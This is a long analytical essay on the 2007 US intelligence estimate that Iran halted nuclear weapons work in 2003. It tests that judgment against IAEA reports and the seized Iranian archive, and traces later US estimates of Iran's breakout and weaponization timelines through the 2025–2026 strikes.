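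Treverton also wants a regular channel for telling the White House which estimates are coming and what they are likely to conclude. He thinks an administration may legitimately influence the questions that analysts study, though not the answers. In 2007 senior officials had several weeks' notice that the judgment might change, but they did not get the final wording, which caused much of the trouble, until a week before publication. A warning channel would have helped more if the officials had also discussed early how to explain a reversal in public.

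Hadley proposed showing how much each judgment matters as well as how confident the agencies are in it. He imagined a pie chart of everything the government would like to know about an issue, with bigger slices for more consequential questions. Each slice would also show how much the agencies knew. Treverton writes that the weaponization slice would have been significant, but smaller than the enrichment slice. The table below applies the idea to the 2007 estimate, with invented slice sizes.

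| Question | Size of slice (invented) | What the agencies judged in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| How soon could Iran have the material for a bomb? | 45% | Probably 2010–2015 (moderate confidence) |
| Does Iran intend to build a bomb? | 25% | Unknown; at a minimum keeping the option open (moderate to high) |
| Is Iran working on the weapon itself? | 20% | Halted in fall 2003 (high); no restart by mid-2007 (moderate) |
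| Could Iran deliver a bomb? | 10% | No key judgment |

With these sizes, a president would see at once that the agencies' most confident finding covered part of a question that made up only a fifth of the problem. As an alternative, Treverton suggests a graph that plots each event's likelihood against its importance, which would show unlikely dangers better. For example, Iran buying a finished weapon, which the agencies could not rule out, would appear as improbable but very important.

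It is hard to decide who should set the sizes. A lawyer asking whether Iran was breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty might give half of the chart to work on the weapon. If analysts choose the sizes, they are ranking the government's priorities, which is close to making policy. If the White House chooses them after seeing the findings, it can shrink the findings it dislikes. The safest time to agree on the sizes would be when the NIC writes the terms of reference, before anyone knows which answer will be awkward.

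### Rewriting the first judgment

Fingar told Bruno how he would have explained the findings to a general reader. He would have begun with the fact that a bomb needs fissile material, which Iran was still working to produce, and ended with the work on the device, which had stopped. The following version of the first judgment does the same and keeps the agencies' own levels of confidence:

> Iran is still enriching uranium, which would be the slowest step toward a nuclear weapon if it decided to build one. But we judge with high confidence that it halted its known work on the weapon itself in fall 2003, and with moderate confidence that it had not resumed this work by mid-2007. We also judge with moderate confidence that Iran probably could produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon sometime in 2010–2015, a forecast that has changed little since 2005. We assess with moderate-to-high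 confidence that Iran is at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons, but we do not know whether it currently intends to develop them.

Almost everything in the new wording comes from the published text. It adds only that enrichment is the slowest step and that the forecast had hardly changed, both of which officials said publicly within months of the release. A reader who stops after one sentence learns that Iran is still enriching uranium, which the sanctions were meant to stop. The new wording also needs no footnote to define a "nuclear weapons program". It limits the high-confidence claim to known work on the weapon, a claim the Energy Department and the NIC also accepted, and leaves the covert uranium work to Judgment F, where the agencies said only that it had "probably" stopped.

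The rewrite also has drawbacks. It is about three times as long as the original sentence, and it puts the most important change since 2005 after something everyone already knew. That comes close to breaking the rule about flagging changed judgments. After Iraq, critics of the administration could have accused the agencies of hiding a finding that weakened the case for war. Opening with enrichment also encourages readers to see enrichment as part of a weapons effort, even with the words "if it decided to build one", and the agencies had promised not to assume that Iran wanted a weapon.

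Reporters would probably still have led with the halt, because it was the news. But they would have had the words "halted its known work on the weapon itself" to quote, which are much harder to mistake for the end of Iran's nuclear program. Most of the benefit of rewording the sentence therefore comes from describing the halted work precisely, which the agencies could have done while keeping the halt at the start.

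## Checking the finding against inspections and the seized archive

The evidence for the halt was secret in 2007, but two later bodies of evidence allow a partial public check. The IAEA published assessments of Iran's weapons work in 2011, 2015 and 2025, and in early 2018 Israeli agents took part of Iran's own records of that work from a Tehran warehouse. Both sources date the end of the main project to late 2003, as the estimate did, and indicate that some research continued. Experts disagree about whether that research amounted to a nuclear weapons program.

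### The IAEA's account of 2011

An annex to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) describes an organized project called the AMAD Plan, which Mohsen Fakhrizadeh ran under the Defense Ministry. Around the turn of the century, the project took over the work of the Physics Research Center, whose telexes Western agencies had intercepted in the 1990s. Most of its activity took place in 2002 and 2003. Its engineers worked on a source of uranium outside the declared program, on high explosives and their detonators, and on fitting a new payload into the nose of the Shahab-3 missile.

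According to governments that supplied information to the agency, senior Iranian officials issued a "halt order" in late 2003 and the work stopped "rather abruptly". Staff stayed on to write up their results, then cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces to leave little evidence of their work.

This account agrees with the 2007 estimate on the date of the halt, but the two are only partly independent. Many of the details come from more than a thousand pages that one government made known to the IAEA in 2005, the same laptop documents that Porter suspects are forged. The IAEA questioned that government about its forensic work and sources, and concluded that the papers were too extensive and complex to be a likely forgery. The agency also had information from more than ten governments, satellite images, and interviews with people who had taken part in relevant activities in Iran. It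 rated all this information "overall, credible". But it did not name the governments, so its date may partly repeat what American intelligence already believed.

The agency acknowledged that it had less evidence of work after 2003. Two governments reported that Iran had experimented with a scaled-down version of an explosive system suited to an implosion weapon, though the experiments were for non-nuclear purposes. Two reported that Iran had made computer models of a bomb's core under compression in 2008 and 2009. One reported that Iran had begun a four-year program on neutron sources around 2006. The agency concluded that some weapons-relevant work might still be going on.

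The IAEA could not settle the matter through its own inspections. Inspectors had visited the Parchin military complex twice in 2005 and found nothing relevant. They later learned of a large steel-walled explosives chamber in a part of the complex they had not visited. The chamber could contain the blast from 70 kilograms of high explosive, enough to test how a nuclear weapon's core compresses.

### The final assessment of 2015

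In July 2015 Iran and six world powers agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which limited Iran's enrichment. Iran also agreed with the IAEA to settle the questions about its past weapons work by the end of the year. In the discussions that followed, Iran denied that the AMAD Plan had been part of any effort to build a nuclear explosive.

The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) contradicted that denial. It concluded that Iran had carried out a range of activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device "as a coordinated effort" before the end of 2003. Some activities took place later, but not as part of a coordinated effort, and the agency had no credible indications of any after 2009. The agency judged that none of the work went beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain skills.

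The IAEA assessed that Iran had modeled a nuclear explosive device on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. This was the firmest finding about the later period, although the IAEA called the calculations incomplete and fragmented.

Other evidence had weakened since 2011. The agency now gave less weight to one sign that Iran had manufactured neutron sources. It also found that the uranium process in the laptop documents was technically flawed and worse than the one Iran already used in its declared program. Porter had cited flaws in that process as a sign of forgery. The agency did not draw that conclusion, and it confirmed other details in the same documents. Inspectors who visited two workshops named in the missile papers found that their features matched the descriptions.

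The Director General entered the suspect building at Parchin in September 2015 and found no chamber. Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives, but samples taken there contained no trace of such chemicals. Since the agency first asked for access in February 2012, Iran had rebuilt parts of the site, demolished five nearby structures and scraped the ground. The agency said this work had seriously undermined its ability to verify anything.

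The agency had received nothing new since 2011 on several subjects, including procurement and preparations for a nuclear test. The Wisconsin Project complained in *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* that the agency had merely restated its earlier evidence on most of the twelve issues. The finding that there were no credible indications of weapons work after 2009 therefore describes the information the agency had received, and is weaker evidence about what was happening in Iran.

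### The comprehensive report of May 2025

In November 2024 the IAEA's Board asked for a full account of nuclear material that Iran might have used without declaring it. The resulting report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), appeared on 31 May 2025 and dealt with four undeclared sites. Inspectors had found particles of man-made uranium at three of them (Turquzabad, Varamin and "Marivan") in 2019 and 2020, as an earlier IAEA report (2025) described. The fourth was Lavisan-Shian, the Physics Research Center's former site, which Iran had cleared long before.

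The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025) called the IAEA's conclusions more definitive than earlier ones. The agency stated that three of the sites had been part of an "undeclared structured nuclear program" that lasted until the early 2000s. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025), a research group in Washington, identifies the three as Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin.

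Iran tested small explosively driven neutron sources on 15 February and 3 July 2003, according to passages of the report quoted by The Jerusalem Post, and used a housing for neutron detectors in an explosive test at Marivan on 15 April. The Times of Israel's *Think tank* relays the institute's summary of four tests at Marivan with full-scale hemispherical implosion systems. In 2011 the IAEA knew of at least one large experiment there.

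The dated tests all took place before the fall of 2003. They strengthen the estimate's judgment that Iran's military had been working on nuclear weapons, and the July test makes it unlikely that the work had already stopped in February, when the drawings on the laptop end. The tests don't show whether the work later restarted. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* stresses that the agency found clear evidence of past safeguards violations but none of a current illicit program. Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna replied in its *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* that the absence of any evidence of diversion to military purposes confirmed that Iran's program was peaceful. That reply addresses the present program and does not explain the 2003 tests.

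### What Israel took from the warehouse

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced on 30 April 2018 that Israel had seized material from the archive. The material came to about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on CDs, which Israeli officials estimate was a fifth of the whole archive. Israel gave the IAEA, the United States, Britain and France complete copies, and showed selections to journalists and researchers.

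*The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) is the fullest independent summary of the archive. Its six authors, from Harvard's Belfer Center, held differing views of the 2015 nuclear deal. Israeli intelligence officials briefed them in January 2019 and said Iran had assembled the archive in 2015 and 2016, as the nuclear negotiations were ending. Iran had indexed the papers in hundreds of binders and hidden them in shipping containers on trailers, ready to move. This suggested to the authors that Iran wanted at least the option of returning to weapons work. Governments also keep records of projects they have ended, though they rarely store them ready to move.

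The papers describe a budgeted plan to build five nuclear weapons of 10 kilotons each and carry out an underground test. One document records that a committee approved the plan. It doesn't name the members, who at the time included President Mohammad Khatami and Hassan Rouhani, then secretary of the Supreme National Security Council. Albright, Heinonen and Stricker (2018) are more cautious about the test. They write in *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* that Iran was considering five possible sites but would have needed a further decision to go ahead.

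The project had also got further than outsiders knew. Israeli officials read the documents as showing that Iran had settled on a final weapon design, developed from several foreign ones, and that more than a dozen foreign experts had helped. Iran had tested neutron sources made with uranium and deuterium, and had a second explosives chamber equipped with flash X-rays. It had dug a tunnel at Parchin for casting and machining uranium parts on an industrial scale, and had bought the equipment but not yet installed it. Arnold and colleagues conclude that the IAEA was wrong in 2015 to say the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies.

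Iran had hardly any centrifuges running in 2003, and one document records money set aside to buy highly enriched uranium abroad. Researchers could not learn how Iran planned to find a seller, or whether it ever found one.

The halt may have delayed Iran only slightly, because its weapon design was so advanced and the uranium was still so far off. Fingar had left open in 2008 the question of how much time Iran lost. But Iran still had a good deal to do. It had mostly used tungsten in its casting trials to avoid leaving traces of uranium, and the authors saw no sign of serious practice with uranium metal.

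The tunnel also shows that the Energy Department and the NIC were right to doubt that intelligence agencies knew of every part of the program. Israel and the United States both knew the tunnel existed, but neither had recognized it as a factory for nuclear bomb parts.

### The meetings of August and September 2003

The papers in the archive most relevant to the 2007 finding date from the weeks before the halt and come from Project 110, the part of the AMAD Plan that was developing the warhead. Albright and colleagues report that the project's technical committee met eight times in August and September 2003 to adapt the work to "new instructions by the Minister of Defense".

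Fereidoun Abbasi-Davani, who later headed Iran's atomic energy organization, urged the participants to distinguish between "overt" and "covert" work. Another speaker defined overt activities as those "that could be explained as part of something else". A third warned that they had no such explanation for neutron research and would need to conceal it. A Defense Ministry official promised that staff numbers would not fall.

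A planning paper, "Re-Planning 110 According to New Instructions", set out how the work would be split into overt and covert parts. The overt part would go to university centers, two of them new, with a suitable supervisor but no formal link to Project 110. The covert part was to complete "the existing timetable of building nuclear weapons". The planners divided the covert work by whether it would leave radioactive traces, and put the contaminating work last. They also wanted everything to be portable, to avoid both spies and "identifiable traces".

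On 25 October 2003, four days after Iran promised three European ministers its full cooperation, Fakhrizadeh wrote that "the general aim is to announce the closure of Project Amad". "Special activities" would continue as the development of scientific know-how. Iran never publicly admitted to a weapons project, so the announcement was presumably meant for insiders. If so, it could explain the intercepted complaints even though some work was to continue. The documents best fit the partial halt, one of the three possibilities in the worked example above.

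The published extracts are less helpful about motive, on which the agencies had claimed high confidence. They show that fear of detection determined how Iran reorganized the work. The planners had evidently learned from the inspectors' discovery of uranium particles at Kalaye Electric in 2003. But the committee was carrying out the minister's instructions, and the extracts do not give his reasons.

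The committee was already meeting in August, so the IAEA's ultimatum of 12 September and the European visit in October cannot have prompted the minister's instructions, although they may have influenced the final order. By August the inspectors had been asking awkward questions for months, and American troops had held Baghdad since April. The governments that informed the IAEA before 2011 attributed the halt to worries about security in and around Iraq. Albright and colleagues mention both the fear of American strikes and the exposure of Iran's secret sites. Arnold and colleagues leave the question open and add another possible reason, which is that members of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's black-market network, which had supplied Iran, were starting to give the network's secrets to the Americans. The archive makes fear of exposure a more plausible motive, but it cannot show whether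 that fear mattered more than the invasion.

### Two readings of the reorganization

The two groups of researchers largely agree about what Iran planned in 2003. Arnold and colleagues write that the stop-work order "did not stop all the work". The project's leaders closed the large, identifiable facilities and decided to fill some remaining technical gaps, partly in the open and partly in secret. Arnold and colleagues found this later effort more coordinated than the IAEA had judged it to be in 2015.

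Accounts disagree about what happened next. Arnold and colleagues say that the archive largely ends in the mid-2000s and reveals little about what Iran intended after the order to halt the work. Its leaders may have still meant to build a weapon eventually, wanted only the option to build one, or reached no formal decision. It is also unclear whether the leadership approved the continued research or the technical experts decided on it themselves.

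Albright and colleagues go further, arguing that the weapons program never stopped but became smaller and more dispersed, under a series of new names. On their account, the 2007 estimate was wrong to judge that the program had halted and that it had not restarted by mid-2007, and Britain, France, Germany and Israel were right to believe that reduced work continued.

The dispute is about whether the evidence shows plans or actual work. The table lists the main items that Albright and colleagues use. SPND is the Persian acronym for the defense research organization that Fakhrizadeh was leading by 2011.

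| Evidence | Date | Origin | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of the Project 110 committee | August–September 2003 | Archive, in Israeli extracts | Plan |
| "Re-Planning 110" | 2003 | Archive | Plan |
| Fakhrizadeh's note on closing the AMAD Plan | 25 October 2003 | Archive, shown by Netanyahu | Plan |
| Demolition at Lavisan-Shian | Late 2003 to mid-2004 | Satellite images | Action: removal of evidence |
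| Fakhrizadeh's memo to 12 department heads | December 2005 | Leak to The Times of London | A successor organization existed |
| Neutron group's four-year outlook | 2007 | Leak to The Times of London | Plan |
| List of SPND officials | Undated | Archive | Some of the same people held posts |
| Reports of experiments and computer studies | After 2003 | IAEA, from member governments | Work reportedly done |

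The archive documents show what Iran planned in 2003 and who later held which posts, but none contains results from weapons research after the halt. The plans are also an unreliable guide to what followed. According to the minutes, staff would not be cut, yet Albright and colleagues themselves describe the later effort as smaller.

The neutron group's 2007 paper is the most suggestive of the later documents. It calls for mobile laboratories and a non-uranium substitute that would avoid contamination, much as planners had wanted in 2003. But it too describes work still to be done. It also closely resembles the four-year neutron program that one government had described to the IAEA, so the two may be a single piece of evidence. The agency reached no clear conclusion on whether Iran carried out that program.

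The best evidence of actual weapons work after 2003 is the IAEA's finding on computer modeling, which it reached before Israel took the archive. That finding supports Albright and colleagues' claim that some weapons work continued, but the modeling was fragmentary and falls well short of a continuing program to build a bomb. They also write that "there is no evidence that the program was ever fully halted". That is true, but a complete halt would leave little evidence. They criticize supporters of the 2015 deal for treating an absence of evidence as proof that work had stopped, but they come close to treating a lack of evidence for a halt as proof that work continued. Arnold and colleagues' more cautious conclusion is better supported.

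### Authenticity, selection and the missing four fifths

Iran says the archive is a fabrication. Its mission to the United Nations said it was "laughably absurd" that the country would leave sensitive papers in "some random warehouse in Tehran". Arnold and colleagues could not rule out forgery with certainty. Their group had no authentication experts or Persian speakers and saw only what Israeli officials chose to show them. They found the archive convincing because it was detailed and agreed with public records. Albright and colleagues had a professional translator check the Israeli translations, but they did not receive the original minutes of the 2003 meetings, which are among the most important papers.

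Agreement with earlier records is weak evidence that the archive is genuine, since a skilled forger would have read the same IAEA reports. Uranium particles are better evidence. In January 2019 the Israeli officials told the Harvard group that the archive pointed to undeclared nuclear material in Iran, but didn't show them the proof. Inspectors then found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites, including a second warehouse, at Turquzabad, where Netanyahu said Iran had kept equipment from the weapons program. The particles make it much harder to dismiss the whole archive as an invention, though they don't authenticate any particular page and cannot show what anyone decided in 2003.

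Selective release is a more serious problem than forgery. Netanyahu presented the archive as proof that the nuclear deal rested on lies, so his government had reason to publicize the most damaging papers. Genuine extracts can still mislead, because readers of the Israeli slides would not know if a participant at one of the eight meetings had objected to the covert plan, or if a minister had later cancelled part of it. Arnold and colleagues say they could not judge whether the archive also held exculpatory information. The IAEA and three governments have the full set of what Israel took and can check for such omissions.

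Nobody outside Iran can check the four fifths of the archive that Israel did not seize. Israeli officials think their share gives a reasonably complete picture because it includes the documents used to manage the whole program. That is a fair argument about the period before the halt, since a budget for five weapons is evidence of a plan for five weapons whatever the other files contain. Conclusions based on what the seized files leave out are much less secure, because the missing papers could include reports on covert experiments in 2005, or an order that ended them. Iran also compiled the archive as a record of a past project, so it may have kept the files on any later work somewhere else.

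### Scoring the 2007 judgments

The scores below are based on the IAEA's reports and the published parts of the archive. "Untested" means this evidence does not settle the matter. The agencies' confidence level appears in brackets after each judgment.

| Judgment in 2007 | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Military bodies were developing nuclear weapons until fall 2003 (high) | Supported | Dated tests in 2003; a budgeted plan for five weapons |
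| Iran halted the program in fall 2003 (high) | Supported for the AMAD Plan, weakened for the program as a whole | Iran closed the main project but planned to continue some covert work |
| It had not restarted the program by mid-2007 (moderate) | Weakened | Computer modeling of a nuclear device between 2005 and 2009; no sign that the large-scale project resumed |
| It halted mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure (high) | Untested | Fear of detection shaped the reorganization, but the minister's reasons are unknown |
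| It was less determined than the agencies had judged since 2005 (none) | Weakened | The agencies inferred this from the halt, and the planners of 2003 still meant to finish the weapons |
| It was at a minimum keeping the option open (moderate to high) | Supported | It kept research groups together and preserved the records |
| Some research since 2003 had civilian or conventional uses and limited value for weapons (high) | Supported, but understated | The 2003 plan used such research as cover for part of the weapons effort |
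| Covert uranium conversion and enrichment had probably halted (none) | Untested | The IAEA had information that the conversion project stopped, but the fate of the AMAD Plan's own centrifuges is unknown |
| Iran had probably imported some weapons-usable material (low) | Untested | A budget for buying it, but no evidence of a purchase |
| It could probably have enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon in 2010–2015 (moderate) | Untested | The forecast assumed that Iran would try, and the IAEA found no sign that it diverted material to weapons |
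| It had the capacity to build nuclear weapons eventually (high) | Supported | A finished design, by the Israeli reading |

The estimate was most accurate about what Iran had been doing before the halt and about the option it was keeping open to develop nuclear weapons. The agencies' weakest judgments were that closing the main project had ended all weapons work and that Iran's leaders had therefore become less determined to build a weapon.

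Iran could have halted its program while some weapons work continued, if "program" means an organized project. The AMAD Plan had a budget, a target of five weapons and an underground factory that had not yet been equipped. Iran shut the plan down in late 2003, and none of the published evidence shows that it later equipped the factory or returned to building the five weapons. A physicist who modeled an imploding core at a university in 2006 would have been doing weapons research without reviving the AMAD Plan.

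However, the agencies' definition of the program, given in a footnote, included "weapon design and weaponization work" and set no minimum scale, so even one such physicist would mean that the halt was incomplete. The IAEA places the modeling between 2005 and 2009, but the studies it described in detail date from 2008 and 2009, which leaves some doubt about whether any modeling took place before the estimate's cutoff in mid-2007. For the earlier years, the IAEA had reports that Fakhrizadeh's organization was arranging a center for hydrodynamic calculations in 2005, and that one of its senior officials had asked a Tehran university for help calculating how a uranium sphere behaves when explosives compress it. If the agencies had defined the program as the organized effort to design and build a weapon, their opening sentence would still be accurate.

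## Updating capability and intent separately, 2008 to 2026

Between 2010 and 2012, US officials reaffirmed the judgment that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in 2003, and the intelligence agencies stood by it for more than a decade afterward. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026) describes the agencies' views through 2025. On capability, they judged that Iran could eventually produce nuclear weapons but had not mastered all the necessary technologies. On intent, they judged that Iran's leaders had not authorized a restart of the program, which they believed had stopped in late 2003.

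Iran's uranium stock changed much more in those years than the judgments did. The 2015 nuclear deal capped the stock at 300 kilograms enriched to 3.67 percent and limited the number of centrifuges, so that Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon, would be at least a year. President Donald Trump announced in 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal, and from July 2019 the IAEA found Iran exceeding the deal's limits.

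The table compares breakout time with US estimates of how long weaponization would take. The totals for 2025 and 2026 come from anonymous sources in a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say*. All other figures come from the Congressional Research Service.

| Estimate | Uranium for one weapon | Weaponization | Both steps |
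|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, under the nuclear deal | At least 1 year | 1 year, at the same time | About 1 year |
| March and April 2022 | As little as 1 week | About 1 year | – |
| March 2023 | – | "Several months" | – |
| Before the June 2025 strikes | Probably less than 1 week | – | 3 to 6 months |
| After the June 2025 strikes | – | – | 9 months to 1 year |
| May 2026 | – | – | Unchanged |

Enrichment was the slowest step toward a bomb in 2007, but by 2022 weaponization took longer. Iran then needed about a week to make the uranium and about a year to finish the weapons work that the agencies believed had stopped in 2003. If Iran had secretly finished that work, it could have been weeks from a bomb.

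The breakout time was always an incomplete measure of how close Iran was to a weapon, because it was based on the assumption that Iran would use its declared plants. The agencies had judged that Iran would more likely use covert ones. A State Department official called the breakout time "a useful metric" for setting goals in the negotiations. Neither the US government nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence that Iran is making fissile material in secret.

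The estimated time for weaponization also fell, from about a year in 2022 to at most six months in 2025, and no official has publicly explained why. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave Congress the "several months" figure without stating his assumptions. Iranian engineers may have learned more, or the later estimates may describe a cruder device, which could lower the figure even if nothing had changed in Iran.

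### From "key activities" to "not building"

Once weaponization had become the slowest step, the most important sentence in any assessment was the one about weapons activity. In their unclassified Annual Threat Assessment for 2024, the agencies wrote that Iran was not undertaking "the key nuclear weapons-development activities necessary to produce a testable nuclear device". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, complained in *Washington Fails — Again — To Gauge Iran's Nuclear Threat* (2024) that the assessment understated the danger, as it had for several years.

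The phrase is missing from later assessments in 2024 and 2025. Another 2024 report warned instead that Iran had "undertaken activities that better position it" to produce a weapon if its leaders chose to. The omission concerns Iran's activity but doesn't establish that Iran had restarted any work. The agencies may have seen some of the key work, or they may only have lost the confidence to rule it out. The Congressional Research Service similarly writes only that Iran "may have resumed" work on the technologies it lacked.

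The replacement wording also does not distinguish activity from capability. Enriching more uranium and modeling an implosion both put a state in a better position to build a bomb, but only the modeling is weapons work. A reader could not tell which the agencies meant.

On 25 March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told senators that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and that Khamenei "has not authorized the nuclear weapons program he suspended in 2003", according to Jewish Insider's *Gabbard* (2025). The longer written assessment uses "not reauthorized", which makes it clearer that he had approved such a program before.

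Her first clause is about activity, and it is weaker than the sentence the agencies had dropped, because computer modeling may be key development work but nobody would call it building a weapon. Her second clause is about intent, in the sense of an order currently in force, and it leaves open whether Khamenei wanted a weapon eventually. It also refers to Khamenei alone, whereas the 2007 estimate had attributed the halt to "Tehran".

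In the same testimony, Gabbard warned that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons, and that public discussion of such weapons, long taboo in Iran, was probably emboldening officials who wanted them. She also said the agencies were watching for a decision to reauthorize the program, Fox News reported. She described growing capability and growing pressure on Khamenei to change his mind, but did not report that he had ordered a weapon built.

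### Israel's case for striking in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran less than three months later. Before the attack, Israeli officials argued that Iran had advanced toward nuclear weapons, according to Ynet's *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026). Israel had also said repeatedly that Iran had taken concrete steps toward weaponization in recent years.

Parchin, the military complex where the IAEA had once looked for an explosives chamber, may have been one site of secret weapons research. The Council on Foreign Relations cites American and Israeli media reports that Israeli aircraft destroyed a building there in October 2024 where scientists could have been doing this research. Israel and some outside experts also contend that Iran preserved key parts of its warhead effort after 2003. The seized archive supports that claim for the planning stage. The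 IAEA's May 2025 findings on weapons work concerned the years before the halt.

The American agencies, by contrast, had judged in March that Khamenei had given no order. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, later said that in June 2025 his agency had no information indicating "a structured systematic program" to build a nuclear weapon.

Grossi's statement is good evidence against a second AMAD Plan but weaker evidence against scattered research, because his inspectors account for nuclear material and such research can be done without it. The media reports about Parchin suggest that research may have taken place there, but a ruined building cannot show whether Iran's leaders had ordered a bomb.

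Both governments could have been right about the facts. Iranian scientists may have been doing weapons-relevant research without a decision to build a weapon, much as Fakhrizadeh's planners had proposed in 2003. The two governments would then have disagreed about how long it was safe to wait. Once the time needed for weaponization had fallen to three to six months, a government that waited for evidence of an order might act too late. But attacking without that evidence might mean going to war over a decision nobody had made, and might help push Iran into making it.

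### Six more months

The United States joined the attack with Operation Midnight Hammer, striking the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants Iran was known to operate. Defense One's *DNI's threat assessment omits foreign election interference* (2026) recounts that a preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency assessment appeared to undercut Trump's claim that the program was "obliterated", while the CIA soon said it had evidence of severe damage. Official documents continued to differ, with the 2025 National Security Strategy describing the program as "significantly degraded" and the 2026 National Defense Strategy using "obliterated".

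The strikes had a more modest effect on the reported time Iran would need to build a weapon, which rose by about six months, from 3–6 months to 9–12 months.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and an Israeli strike killed Ali Khamenei. Trump had listed preventing an Iranian nuclear weapon among the war's aims, but two months later sources told Reuters that the estimate had not changed. American aircraft had mostly attacked conventional forces, military industry and the leadership. Israel hit some nuclear targets, including a uranium-processing facility in late March, but few major ones remained that bombs could readily and safely destroy. Eric Brewer, who once led US intelligence assessments of Iran's nuclear program, was not surprised. He said that, as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably in underground sites too deep for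 American munitions.

The estimate measures how long Iran would need to build a bomb once it began, and it stays the same for as long as Iran does not begin. An unchanged estimate in the spring of 2026 therefore does not mean that Iran was nine months closer to a bomb than it had been the previous summer.

Trump gave a much shorter time. He told congressional leaders on 4 March that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon "within two weeks" without the attack, according to *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes* (Hall and Schneid, 2026). Two weeks is close to the breakout time before June 2025, when the centrifuges were running and weaponization would still have taken months. The enrichment plants on which that figure was based had been wrecked by February 2026.

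The official estimate could overstate or understate Iran's ability to build a bomb. Israel has killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists, and David Albright, who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, thinks this has made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. He told Reuters that although "knowledge can't be bombed", know-how can be destroyed. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and others argue that Iran can no longer defend its sites if it rushes for a weapon. That is a reason to expect a rush to fail, not to expect it to take longer. The sources described a broad consensus among the agencies, with some outlying assessments.

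### The uranium nobody has checked

The largest uncertainty in the estimate concerns 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, which the IAEA has been unable to verify since the June 2025 strikes. Its inspectors could measure the stock before then, but the agency withdrew them after the strikes, and Iran has since refused access to key sites. The IAEA believes the material is still in Iran and that about half of it was in tunnels at Isfahan. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in March 2026 that it was "under the rubble" and that Iran had "no plan" to recover it.

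Uranium enriched to 60 percent needs little more work to reach weapons grade. It contains about two-thirds of a kilogram of other uranium isotopes for each kilogram of uranium-235, compared with roughly 140 kilograms in natural uranium. Ignoring losses, Iran has therefore already removed more than 99 percent of the other isotopes it would have to remove.

The IAEA estimates that the stock would be enough for ten bombs after further enrichment, or one for every 44 kilograms. A partial count is therefore nearly useless for judging how soon Iran could have its first weapon. If inspectors found 390 kilograms, the missing 50 would still be enough for a bomb. If the half at Isfahan were permanently sealed in, the rest would be enough for five. Reuters similarly concluded that significantly impeding the program may require destroying or removing the stock.

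Even without inspections, the amount of uranium Iran has is still fairly certain. Inspectors recorded it before they left, and American and Iranian officials agree that Iran has not resumed enrichment. CIA Director John Ratcliffe told senators in March 2026 that Iran had "exactly the same amount" as before. The CIA could hardly have measured this without inspectors, so his statement probably means that it had seen no sign of enrichment. The uranium's location and whether Iran can reach it are much less certain, because satellites can photograph a blocked tunnel entrance but not the containers behind it.

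Nobody outside Iran has a reliable count of its centrifuges either. In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that, according to Israeli intelligence, Iran had moved thousands of them into Pickaxe Mountain, a deep underground complex near Natanz. Gulf News' *Iran's new leader Mojtaba Khamenei seen as more hawkish on nuclear arms* adds that their origin is unknown and that Iran has kept IAEA inspectors out. Iran ended the nuclear deal's extra monitoring in February 2021, so it had more than four years before the strikes to build or store machines that inspectors could not track. Some US officials thought Iran moved the centrifuges into the mountain to protect them from American bombs. That would preserve a capability whether or not Iran meant to use it for weapons.

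These gaps should widen the range around the estimate of nine months to a year. If Iran could retrieve 44 kilograms of the uranium and had enough working centrifuges at a hidden site, enrichment might again take only weeks, and the total would fall back toward the three to six months of early 2025. If Iran cannot retrieve the uranium, it might need well over a year. An analyst could reasonably keep the same central estimate but with less confidence.

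Detection has also become harder. An official spokesperson said in August 2024 that US intelligence could detect an Iranian effort to build a weapon, but inspectors were still visiting Iran's declared plants then.

### Gabbard's written and spoken testimony

On 18 March 2026, less than three weeks into the war, Gabbard presented that year's threat assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee. The three official texts from that day each describe Iran's recovery from the 2025 strikes differently.

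In their 2026 assessment, the US intelligence agencies wrote that before the war Iran "was intending to try to recover" from the devastation of its nuclear infrastructure (Office of the Director of National Intelligence [ODNI], 2026). According to Gabbard's prepared remarks, in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), there had been "no efforts" since the strikes to rebuild enrichment, and cement closed the entrances to the bombed underground sites. But in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) left this passage out and told the Senate Intelligence Committee that Iran "was trying to recover from the severe damage".

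The first two texts are compatible, because a government can intend to rebuild its enrichment plants and not yet have started. The spoken version is harder to reconcile with them because Gabbard dropped the words "intending to", which turned a statement about Iran's intent into one about its activity. The activity she described seems to be what her prepared remarks had denied. The versions are consistent only if "nuclear infrastructure" means something other than enrichment, such as tunnels or laboratories, and she did not make that distinction.

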